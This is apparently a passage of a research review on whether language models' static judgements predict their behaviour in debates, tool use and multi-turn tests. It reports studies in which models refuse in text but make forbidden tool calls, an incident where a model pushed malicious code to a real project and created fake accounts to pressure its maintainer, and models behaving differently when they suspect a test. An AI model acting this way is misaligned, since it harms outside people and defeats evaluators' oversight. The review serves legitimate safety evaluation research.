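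The critic's opening message produced nearly all the benefit, and later speeches added nothing measurable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found an exception when using debate to train models. An extra turn by the first debater helped when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. In preliminary experiments with the normal judge, the extra turn did not help. A weaker judge can gain more from a longer debate, which a simple capability threshold would not predict.

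### The task and the rules of the debate

Whether debate helps also depends on the debaters' goals. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had models look for errors in GPT-4's answers. In competitive debates, two models took opposite sides and tried to convince a judge. In collaborative debates, they added missing evidence and conceded points the other got right. If they agreed from the start, there was no collaborative debate. The judge was always the same model as the first debater.

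The table gives average F2 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise missed errors more than false alarms. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B were the debaters in both rows.

| Judge | Judging alone | Competitive debate | Collaborative debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.2 | 56.4 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.7 | 80.2 | 86.2 |

Both models did worse in competitive debate than when judging alone, and better in collaborative debate. GPT-4o mini scored only 24.9 when it judged competitive debates with DeepSeek-R1 as its opponent.

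Chen and colleagues explain the risk with a short argument from probability. Let Y be the right answer, X what the judge already knows, and M the debaters' messages. If debaters care only about winning, they may write equally persuasive messages for true and false positions. The messages then carry no information about the answer, so

P(Y | X, M) = P(Y | X).

An ideal judge would ignore such messages and do as well as it does alone, but a real judge may be misled and do worse. This is a worst case. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people did learn from advocates who had been told to win. But in the error-detection debates, invented evidence and overconfident claims were most common under the competitive rules.

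### Does accuracy on single claims predict accuracy on debates?

Nobody has tested this directly by measuring many judges on single claims and then on debates about other claims. Rough comparisons from published figures give conflicting results.

Carro and colleagues tested eight AI judges, which ranked in nearly the same order before and after the debates, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This figure overstates how well a separate test would predict performance on debates, because the judges answered the same questions both times and mostly kept their answers. Much of the correlation also comes from the gap between large and small models. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were within two points of one another before the debates, but GPT-5.2 finished 11 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.

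Debate can also nearly eliminate a difference between judges. Elasky and colleagues gave the same programming debates to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B. When shown solutions without any arguments, it scored 80.1 and Qwen3.5-35B scored 66.1. On full debates, they scored 83.7 and 83.3. The critic had apparently supplied most of what the stronger judge could work out alone, so a developer who chose the judge that did better without arguments would have gained almost nothing.

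GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B were almost equal when judging alone but 24 points apart as judges of competitive debates. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with more randomness in the models' answers, GPT-4o mini scored higher than Llama alone (81.0 against 77.3) but lower as a judge of debates (62.1 against 71.0). Some of the difference in debate scores may be due to the order of the debaters, which changed along with the judge.

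There is even less evidence about people, because each participant in the two 2026 experiments judged only one debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, and their accuracy varied less from person to person in debates. Debate may therefore narrow the differences between human judges too, but this comparison is with consultancy, not with verdicts on bare claims.

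## Whether judgements in text predict tool use

A judge's verdict on a debate is text that has no effect until somebody acts on it. An agent with tools can act on its own verdict by making a tool call, and the software that runs the call puts the result into the agent's next prompt.

When agents can use tools as well as exchange messages, a tool call can have an effect, such as a payment or a deleted file, before anyone has read the call. The call's result is another message, which the agent can believe or doubt as it would one from a peer. A judgement in text predicts such an agent's behaviour only if it matches the agent's actions as well as its words.

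### Refusals that come with a forbidden call

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, compared what six models wrote with what they did. The models received improper requests in six fields, including finance, education and law, along with a few imitation tools for each field. Most requests used known tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, was neutral, told the model to check that every action was authorised, or encouraged it to use tools. The researchers scored each run in three ways:

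- Safe in action: the model made no forbidden call, according to fixed rules.
- Safe in words: its final message refused the request and contained none of the personal data planted in the tools.
- GAP: the run was safe in words but not in action.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | No forbidden call, safety prompt | GAP, neutral prompt | GAP, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 2% | 1% |
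| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 21% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 4% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 8% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 7% | 4% |

Even with the safety prompt, 219 of about 4,500 runs combined a refusal with a forbidden call. A low GAP does not mean a model is safe, because a model that never refuses has a GAP of zero. With the safety prompt, models made forbidden calls in about 35% of runs. The final message refused without giving away personal data in only about one in seven of those runs.

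The order of events could innocently explain some of the 219 cases. The tools run before the model writes its final message, so a model may look something up, see that the data are sensitive and then refuse to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this but find it harder to believe for the 167 cases with a single forbidden call. Yet a single call is what we would expect if a model looked something up once and then refused to share it. This may also explain the study's most striking figure. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, 79.3% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call, but under that prompt the model was instructed to call the relevant tools *before* responding.

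Looking up the data can itself be a violation, whatever the model writes afterwards. But the study scored text and tool calls from the same run and never made the requests in a chat without tools. It shows that a model can refuse in text and still make a forbidden call, but it doesn't test whether a refusal in chat predicts what a model does once it has tools.

The imitation tools probably raised the number of forbidden calls. They required no login and returned all their data whatever the model asked for. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the trick in the request and decided not to comply, but then made the forbidden calls anyway, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would decide whether to allow them. The tools in that run did have such controls, which blocked the calls. A model that reasons this way expects another system to check its calls, whereas nothing checks a chat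 answer before the user reads it.

With the neutral prompt, blocking software reduced the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It did not measurably reduce the share of runs with a forbidden attempt. It could hardly have, because a model got no sign of the block until it made a forbidden call, and one such call was enough to fail the run.

### The same request with and without tools

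Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared the two settings in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in sets of three. Each set made the same request in a chat without tools, with tools, and with tools plus pressure to comply. Half of the sets were harmful, which gave 384 harmful requests per model. They tested five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and used 20 fixed rules to define forbidden tool calls.

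Their measure, conditioned divergence, covers only the requests that a model refused in chat:

divergence = requests refused in chat that led to a forbidden call with tools / all requests refused in chat.

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat, but when it had tools it made forbidden calls on about 150 of those 289, a divergence of 52%. The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, gives the corresponding percentage for requests that the model had not refused in chat.

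| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence | Divergence under pressure | Forbidden calls on requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% | 48% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% | 41% |

The often-quoted gap of 66% is thus the figure for one model under pressure. With ordinary prompts, the range is 10% to 52%.

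Every model made forbidden tool calls less often on requests it had refused in chat than on those it had not. The rate was about half as high for Llama and Gemma, though the differences for Qwen and Command R could be due to chance. Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that refusal in text does not predict safety with tools is therefore too strong for individual requests. It fits comparisons between models better. Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen made forbidden calls on 54% of all harmful requests and Llama on 29%.

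Forced choices cannot explain the gap, because the models were free to answer in text. With ordinary prompts, they made no tool call on 41% to 89% of the harmful requests, depending on the model. Every call Command R made on a harmful request was forbidden, so its low divergence mostly reflects how rarely it used tools.

The use of simulated tools may explain part of this difference. The researchers recorded the tool calls without executing them, so a model that would have looked first and refused afterwards never had the chance to refuse. The prompts also differed in wording. Those with tools asked for particular tools by name, while the chat prompts did not mention tools, and the researchers say they cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of having tools. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, naming the tools made a significant difference for only one of the six models,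 GPT-5.2, at about 10 points. That suggests wording is not the main cause, though those models were larger. Testing a chat prompt with the same wording but no tools attached would separate the two effects.

The system prompt also affects this divergence. A safety prompt reduced it from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. A developer who measured refusals with one system prompt and deployed the agent with another could badly misjudge some models.

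Gupta and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity that differed between harmful and benign chat requests, and used its strength as a signal of refusal. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when tools were available. In all five, a weaker signal made a forbidden call more likely. Restoring the signal to its chat level removed 13% to 34% of the forbidden calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly because the models then made no call at all. Of the calls they still made, at least 80% were forbidden. The signal seems to influence whether a model makes a call more than whether that call is forbidden.

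### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a sharper split between a model's judgements and its actions. In July 2026, it tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reported that this caused no real-world harm.

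In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in a simulation and compared what models did with what the same models said when asked about it separately. The more evidence Mythos 5 had that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, the more often it answered that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every observed run, regardless of the evidence. Adding an explicit note not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. A static experiment that asked Mythos 5 about this attack would have obtained the right verdict, but would have wrongly predicted that the model would not continue the attack.

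Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they called the attack harmful. The size of this gap between judgement and action depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

One likely reason for the gap is that a question about harm prompts a model to reason about harm, while an agent in the middle of a task may never do so. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than the other models when asked whether the maintainer was real. All of these reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated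 reasoning. They suspect that training to complete tasks causes it, but had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Newer Claude models may really have improved, but they also recognised much more often that they were being tested for alignment, so the researchers could not tell how they would behave outside a test.

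### Rankings of agents after one turn and after several

Even if verdicts and actions differ, a short test might still show which model is best for longer work with tools. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 coding agents on 72 programming tasks in conversation with a simulated user. The user's opening report could be vague or wrong about the cause of the problem, and the user revealed more after each attempt. Software tests checked the code after every turn. The table shows the share of tasks the four leading agents had solved by a given turn.

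| Agent | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 5 | Turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 76.4% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 77.8% | 81.9% |

Claude Fable 5.1 solved 78.6% of a set of 42 single-turn tasks, and the next best agent solved 64.3%. In a separate test where the agents conversed, Fable was the best agent at the first turn, but GPT-6 Astra was the best at the eighth. Fable's clear lead on the single-turn tasks therefore didn't predict which agent would be best later in a conversation.

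But the final order is far from certain. GPT-6 Astra led Fable by four tasks at the eighth turn, and some of Fable's failures were refusals. Of the 55 pairs of agents, only five differed significantly at the first turn and five over the whole conversation.

Across all 11 agents, the rank correlation between the first turn and the eighth is only about 0.15, compared with about 0.78 between the second and the eighth. The totals are cumulative, which raises both figures, but a single round of feedback evidently made the test much more informative. First-turn results partly reflect how well an agent guesses what an incomplete report means. Also, 22 of the 72 tasks contained a second problem that the user raised only later, so an agent could hardly finish them in one turn.

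In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) found that two scores for the same conversations can rank models very differently. Nine models each held 2,620 conversations with a simulated user, who made one incomplete request and two follow-up requests. An AI judge rated the quality of each conversation on five aspects, including correctness and efficiency. It also decided whether the agent had fully met each request, which gave the task success rate.

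The rank correlation between quality and success was only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest quality score, 0.817 out of 1, but ranked eighth of nine in success, meeting 56.3% of requests. GLM-5.2 ranked seventh in quality but second in success, meeting 67.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked second in quality and first in success.

Much of this disagreement comes from what the quality score rewards. In the published figures, correctness alone has a rank correlation of 0.60 with task success, while efficiency has a correlation of only 0.15. GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest tool calls of any model, 3.6 per conversation, which counts as efficient even when the user doesn't get an answer. Noise in the scores may also contribute, since people agreed with the judge less on quality than on success.

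The models' ranking by success on the first request correlated at about 0.93 with their ranking by the same measure on the third, although all nine did worse on the later requests. The scoring may have caused some of that decline, because the judge saw only the current request's tool results and could mark down an agent that correctly reused earlier ones. In *ToolTurns*, changing the judge's question therefore affected the ranking far more than continuing the conversation did.

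### Whether agents believe a tool's result

A tool's result can be wrong, just like a peer's message, and models differ in how readily they doubt it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested models in 100 simulated scenarios where a language model invented the tool results. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its reasoning included a statement that the results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models.

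In any test with imitation tools, a model may act more recklessly than it would in real use if it believes nothing is real, or more carefully if it suspects a safety test. Tests can also penalise justified doubt. In *ToolTurns*, the tool results came from stored responses or from a language model, and the judge checked the agent's answers against them, so an agent that corrected a wrong result could lose credit.

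When agents work together, one may report a tool's result to another, such as "I ran the tests and they all pass". The second agent can believe this, doubt it or run the tests itself. An agent that can check a claim needs to rely less on who made it or how many peers agree, so source labels and majorities might matter much less than in experiments where a model only judges text. But an agent might also skip the check when it trusts the speaker.

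The closest experiment is *Tool-MAD* (2026), in which debating agents use search tools to fetch new evidence during the debate. On fact-checking tasks, this method outperformed two earlier debate methods by up to 35.5% and 5.5%. These comparisons cover whole systems, so they do not isolate the effect of checking a peer's claim. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), the main prompt tells agents to "verify" their previous answer against their peers' answers, but this only makes them reread the answers.

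Nobody appears to have compared how agents respond to the same claim from a peer when they have a tool that could check it and when they don't. It is therefore untested whether agents that can check a peer's claims adopt them as often as models do in text experiments.

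## How to design an interactive test that can be compared with a static one

Most of the experiments described so far compare two settings that differ in several ways at once, so when the results differ, it is hard to tell which change was responsible. Researchers can solve this by running a series of conditions, each of which differs from the previous one in only one respect.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) came close to such a series by testing whether models that give safe answers in chat also control a robot safely. Six models received eleven tasks, each combining a harmless instruction with a danger in the surroundings, such as a cotton curtain just above the candle the robot was to light. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how often the models chose the dangerous action.

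| Setting | Dangerous action |
|---|---|
| Chat about an imagined robot | 14% |
| Chat in which the model is the robot | 13% |
| Photograph instead of a written description | 24% |
| Answer as a plan of robot commands | 32% |
| One command at a time, with text reports | 38% |
| One command at a time, with a simulated robot arm | 47% |

Each step changed one thing, except the step to a plan of commands, which changed the format of both the model's input and its answer. A test of only the first and last settings would have shown the 33-point rise but not the steps at which it happened. Even with six settings, eleven tasks were too few to locate the rise precisely, and only the step to a photograph was statistically significant by itself. The candle task shows how a step can change more than the researcher intended. The models lit the candle in 57 of 60 runs with a photograph but in only 14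 of 60 with text reports, which made the danger easier to recognise by stating the curtain's height above the candle.

### One question in six conditions

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model believes a claim more readily from a human engineer than from another AI. They collect several hundred short programs, each with a claim such as "this function returns 0 for an empty list". Half the claims are false. Every condition ends with the same private question: "Is the claim correct? Answer yes or no." The label effect is the share of claims the model accepts from the engineer minus the share it accepts from the AI. The numbers in the table are invented.

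| Condition | Accepts from engineer | Accepts from AI | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement (no author: 70%) | – | – | – |
| Named speaker | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| Reply to the model's own answer | 62% | 52% | 10 points |
| Frozen transcript | 61% | 55% | 6 points |
| Live exchange | 63% | 58% | 5 points |
| Live exchange with tools | 51% | 50% | 1 point |

The step from a bare statement to a named speaker measures the same label effect as an ordinary static experiment. Here, compared with the bare statement, the engineer's name adds six points and the AI's name subtracts six. The final question must not change to "Is the speaker correct?", because a model may judge a speaker by a different standard than a statement.

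**From named speaker to reply.** The model now gives its own answer first, then reads the labelled claim as a reply to it. The label effect falls from 12 to 10 points, and this difference measures how much having its own answer changes the effect. A model can give in only on claims it disagrees with, so researchers should record its answer to every claim beforehand and compare the same claims in all conditions. They also need a control condition with no peer.

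The next change is from a reply to a frozen transcript, where the labelled claim appears in a recorded discussion with several speakers. The difference in results between the two measures the effect of the surrounding messages. To keep the model's own answer in the test, researchers can record one discussion that follows a "yes" and one that follows a "no", and show each model the one that fits what it said. Filler of the same length is again a useful baseline.

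In the interactive test, the other agents respond to what the tested model writes. They should run on the same models and instructions that produced the static test's transcript, and the software should insert the labelled claim word for word in the same round as in that transcript. The label can also affect the tested model indirectly, because other agents may trust the engineer and repeat the claim. An extra condition that hides the label from the other agents would show how much of the effect is indirect.

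**From live exchange to tools.** The tested model can now run the function. The change in the label effect measures how much checking replaces trust. Researchers should record both the model's answer and whether it ran the function. To keep the two prompts almost identical, both can describe the tool, with one saying that it is out of order.

Each of these differences depends on the order of the steps. If the tools had been added right after the named speaker, they might have removed 11 points in one step, and adding the transcript might then have changed nothing. A few conditions outside the series, such as a named speaker with tools, are easy to add and would show whether this happens. Researchers should also repeat every condition in several prompt layouts, since layout alone can shift a score.

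### Frozen and live conversations

Frozen conversations are popular because they cost little to run and every model gets the same text. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) used them to measure how earlier turns affect a model's answers. They asked each model the same question twice, once alone and once at the end of a conversation with up to eight user turns. The question made sense by itself, so the model didn't need the earlier turns to answer it. Another model then compared the two answers. GPT-5 Chat's answer in conversation won 40.2% of the comparisons and GPT-5.2's won 47.6%, where 50% would mean no difference. Qwen 3 8B did slightly better in conversation, at 53.2%.

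GPT-4 had written the earlier replies in all these conversations, so every tested model had to continue another model's conversation. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this matters. In its test, a simulated user reveals requirements bit by bit. For example, the owner of a small bakery with two part-time employees keeps adding commitments and finally asks for a rollout plan. The model passes only if it points out that the bakery cannot manage all this. The researchers supplied the conversation in four ways for the same 200 cases.

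| How the model received the conversation | Passed |
|---|---|
| A complete recording, to which the model adds only the final answer | 32.5% |
| Recorded user messages, with the model writing its own replies | 35.0% |
| A live simulated user who reacts to the model | 36.5% |
| Scripted messages that state the planned facts in fixed wording | 43.5% |

With 200 cases, the four-point range among the first three rows could easily be due to chance. The scripted messages gave the highest pass rate, probably because they stated every fact clearly. Judging by these averages, recorded and live conversations give similar results.

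Individual verdicts, however, often changed when a model was given messages from another model's conversation. Chen and colleagues picked scenarios that one model had passed live and another had failed. When they gave the failing model the user messages from the passing model's conversation, it passed in 45.8% of cases. When they did the reverse, the model that had passed live failed in 54.2% of cases. Including the other model's replies raised these figures to 62.5% and 60.4%.

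The choice of pairs could have produced part of this result. Each pair started with one "pass" and one "fail", so every change counted as a move towards the other model. Some verdicts would have changed without any borrowing, because a model that failed by bad luck will sometimes pass on a second try. To measure this, Chen and colleagues also replayed models' own earlier conversations to them. Replaying only the user messages changed 3.6% of the verdicts, and replaying the whole conversation changed none, so luck in the model's replies explains little of the effect.

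However, the control does not account for random variation in the simulated user's messages. The user would have written somewhat different messages in a second live conversation with the same model, and those might also have changed the verdict. Replaying those messages would be a stricter control. The figure of about half also applies only to scenarios on which two models disagreed. Even so, a researcher who ranks models on one set of recordings may be measuring how well each one handles the consequences of another model's replies. Using recordings from several models, including the tested one, would reduce this risk.

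### All the information in one prompt

TurnFlow also includes a condition that closely resembles a static experiment. The researchers took cases that a model had consistently failed, put everything the user had said into one prompt and asked for the final answer. For comparison, they did the same with cases the model had consistently passed.

| Type of problem | Failures that became passes | Passes that remained passes |
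|---|---|---|
| Facts that change along the way | 81.2% | 91.0% |
| Conflicting constraints | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| A firm rule against a preference | 54.7% | 73.0% |
| Demands that keep growing | 34.4% | 55.0% |
| A goal that no longer makes sense | 1.6% | 13.6% |

Half of the 320 failures became passes, so in these cases the model could solve the problem but went wrong during the conversation. Chen and colleagues say that consistent passes were "largely unaffected", but this is true only of the first two rows. When demands kept growing, the models lost almost half of their passes, and when the goal no longer made sense, they lost 19 of 22. For these kinds of problems, the single prompt is a different test rather than an easier version of the same one. A series that uses it as the static end should include the consistent passes, because the failures alone can only show improvement.

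### How many independent answers a conversation contains

Researchers who collect many answers from each conversation can easily overestimate their evidence, because answers within a conversation resemble one another. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this resemblance as the share of the total variance that lies between conversations. If ρ is 0, two answers from the same conversation are no more alike than two from different ones. If ρ is 1, all answers in a conversation are the same. With m answers per conversation, the design effect is

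DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and N answers are worth about N / DEFF independent ones. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the formula comes from survey research of the 1960s, and the average m works reasonably well if conversations differ in length.

Suppose that 100 conversations yield 20 answers each and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 2,000 answers provide about as much information as 300 independent ones, and the margin of error is 2.6 times as wide as it would be if all 2,000 were independent. Longer conversations would hardly help, because 100 conversations of any length can never provide more information than 100 / 0.3, or about 333, independent answers.

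Such values occur in practice. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, 20 answers to each of 120 prompts had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth only 407 independent ones. The correlation can also be much lower. In groups of eight agents, *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* found design effects of at most 1.91. Researchers therefore need a pilot to estimate ρ before deciding how many conversations to run. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adds that the formula is only an approximation, so the final analysis should not rest on it alone.

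In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) tested whether 66 measures of individual turns were related to labels marking manipulative behaviour in 202 conversations between people and chatbots. When he treated all turns as independent, 65 relationships were significant. When he allowed for the dependence between turns, 30 of the 65 (46.2%) no longer were. This collection is unusually dependent because one user supplied 79.1% of the data. In three public collections of human dialogue, between 0% and 5.3% of the significant relationships lost significance.

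*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists three remedies. Researchers can average the answers within each conversation and analyse the averages, fit a statistical model with a separate level for conversations, or use a cluster bootstrap. A cluster bootstrap repeatedly draws whole conversations at random from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time to see how much it varies. With few conversations, the last two methods can make results look more certain than they are.

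The right analysis also depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. In the first four conditions of the series, every answer can come from a fresh session, so the same claim can appear once with each label, and comparing the two answers removes differences in difficulty between claims. In a live exchange, a label in one message can affect everything that follows, including what other agents write. If the same claim carries the engineer's label in round one and the AI's in round two, the second answer reflects both labels. Researchers must then assign labels at random to whole conversations, so that each conversation contains only one label for the tested claim.

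Researchers can still reduce noise by matching conversations. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how agents' opinions become alike, the researchers ran each of 36 combinations of model, topic and random seed once with the agents alone and once on each of three networks, then compared the matched runs. They warn that combinations with the same seed share starting opinions and networks, so the 36 are not fully independent.

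Detecting a change in a label effect takes a lot of data. Measuring the change from 10 to 5 points, for instance, requires comparing four acceptance rates. With n independent answers per rate, the standard error of the measured change can be as large as 1/√n, which is 2.5 points for n = 1,600. A true change of five points would then have only about an even chance of being significant. At 20 answers per conversation and ρ = 0.3, getting the equivalent of 1,600 independent answers for one rate takes 536 conversations.

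### Equal amounts of text

An agent in a long exchange reads and writes more than a model that gives one verdict, and the extra text can change the result even if the interaction itself has no effect. *MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) therefore held the amount of text constant. Two copies of a model each saw something the other could not, such as one of two pictures, and had to solve a problem together. Each could write 128 tokens in total. With two turns, each player sent one message of up to 128 tokens, and with 16 turns, each sent up to eight messages of 16 tokens. Players can always split a long message, so good players should never do worse with more turns.

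Most models did not improve with more turns, and all of them got worse when one player had to pick out the picture that the other was describing. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason before each message, its accuracy on questions about two pictures fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with 16. When it could not, its accuracy rose from 53.2% to 59.3%. Models improved a lot in a game where the players had to find the one person listed in both their tables, but so did a simple program that named people at random, because more turns gave it more guesses. At 16 turns, this program beat every model but one.

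In one of the picture games, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on average, so it exchanged less text than its token budget allowed. Researchers should therefore report how many tokens the agents used as well as the limit.

Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to equalise communication, not computation, so they did not count the tokens a model spends on private reasoning. In a comparison with a static judgement, computation also matters, because an agent that answers in five rounds has had five chances to reason. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* therefore equalised the planned number of model calls. Groups of eight copies of a Qwen model discussed a budget for 30 rounds, while other copies reasoned alone with the same number of calls. All the copies took a short personality questionnaire before and after.

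Summed over five traits, the answers of copies that had talked shifted by 0.92 points more than those of copies that had neither talked nor worked alone. For copies that had worked alone, the extra shift was 0.69 points. In a second scenario, the figures were 0.91 and 0.71. About three quarters of the apparent effect of interaction therefore arose without a partner, and the remaining quarter was not statistically significant. If a series of tests goes straight from a single answer to a long live exchange, researchers may attribute all of this shift to the other agents.

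### Simulated users

If an agent will work with other agents, researchers can test it with the same models that developers will use. If it will work with people, researchers usually have a language model play the people, which can distort the result. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks, then repeated the tasks with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. Simulated customers were more cooperative and gave more details at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, it wrote very short messages in 1% of its turns, compared with 29% for people. In a small trial, telling one simulator to behave more like a real customer made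 it less realistic overall.

Changing the model that simulates the user can also change the agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), one agent's success rate differed by almost nine points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 played the user. The score can change even when the simulated user's replies are almost all correct. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), researchers checked 312 replies by a simulated user and found only four wrong, but the agent completed 39.2% of the tasks with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5% with GPT-5.

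An interactive test is more likely to run as intended when the simulated user is tightly controlled. Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of simulated user in 40 scenarios. The first was a model that received the whole scenario and could decide for itself what to reveal. It ran the test as intended in only three scenarios, and it often failed because it ended the conversation before asking the decisive question. The second followed a fixed plan of what to say in each turn and ran the test as intended in 14 scenarios. The third did so in 35. It used a language model to interpret each reply from the tested model, fixed rules to choose the user's next step, and a language model to put that step into words.

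For experiments on source labels, the worst fault in a simulated user would be favouritism. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made a simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback, which changed the agents' scores and ranks. None of four existing sets of quality checks detected the favouritism. If a simulated user is friendlier to an "engineer" than to an "AI", the experiment will show a label effect that the tested model did not cause. It is safest not to tell the simulated user which label the researchers are testing.

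### Errors of model graders

Researchers often use a language model to grade free-text answers. Let q₁ be the share of true "yes" cases that the grader marks "yes", and q₀ the share of true "no" cases that it marks "no". If the grader marks a share p of all answers "yes", the true share is about

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, with q₁ and q₀ estimated from a sample that people have also graded. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.8, a measured rate of 60% corresponds to a true rate of about 57%. A true difference of 10 points would appear as 7, because the grader's errors multiply every difference by q₁ + q₀ − 1.

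Grading errors distort the comparison more if they differ between conditions. Suppose a model accepts half of the claims both in a static test and in an exchange. If the grader is right 90% of the time on static answers, the measured acceptance rate is 50%. If long conversations lower q₀, its accuracy on rejected claims, to 0.7 while q₁, its accuracy on accepted claims, stays at 0.9, the measured rate is 60%, and the exchange seems to have made the model more trusting. Researchers therefore need a human-graded sample from every condition. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small samples make the correction unstable, and that a grader's error rates may differ between the models it grades.

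The robot experiment shows that a high rate of agreement can be misleading. Alt used a model to grade the four settings without a control loop, and it agreed with him on 48 of 50 answers. But the model called only three of those answers "unsafe", and he disagreed with two of those verdicts. For the two settings with a control loop, software read the outcome from the simulation. If the grader called too many chat answers unsafe, the true rise was larger than 33 points.

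Having the same model grade an item repeatedly does not replace a human check. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by one model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings. Ending each condition with a fixed yes-or-no question, as in the series above, avoids the need for a grader.

### Borrowed designs, suspicion and model versions

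Many experiments on agents copy designs from human psychology, and some of these designs fail on language models. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, actors gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant answered. Models' training texts describe this experiment and its outcome, so a model that follows the majority may only be reproducing the textbook result. Researchers can reduce this risk by using new content and not mentioning conformity.

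An agent given a persona that "values group harmony" may agree with everyone regardless of what the experiment varies, in which case the experiment measures the effect of the persona. Other designs depend on differences between participants, such as those in which each participant estimates what share of the group holds the same view. Copies of one model agree with one another far more than people do, so an estimate that would be sensible for a human group looks much too low. A model may also refuse to answer more often in one condition than in another, so the remaining answers are no longer comparable. Refusals should count as a separate result.

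A model may also behave differently if it notices that it is being tested. Alt placed ordinary tasks before each dangerous one to make the test less obvious, but the visible reasoning still showed suspicion in 19% of runs without a control loop and 6% of runs with one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted dangerously in 24% of the runs in which it was suspicious and 39% of the others. Part of this gap may arise because suspicion was more common in the settings where the model was safer anyway. Even if suspicion caused all 15 points, it could not explain why this model's rate of dangerous action rose from 2% in chat to 80% with the simulated arm. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that counts of visible suspicion are a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it does.

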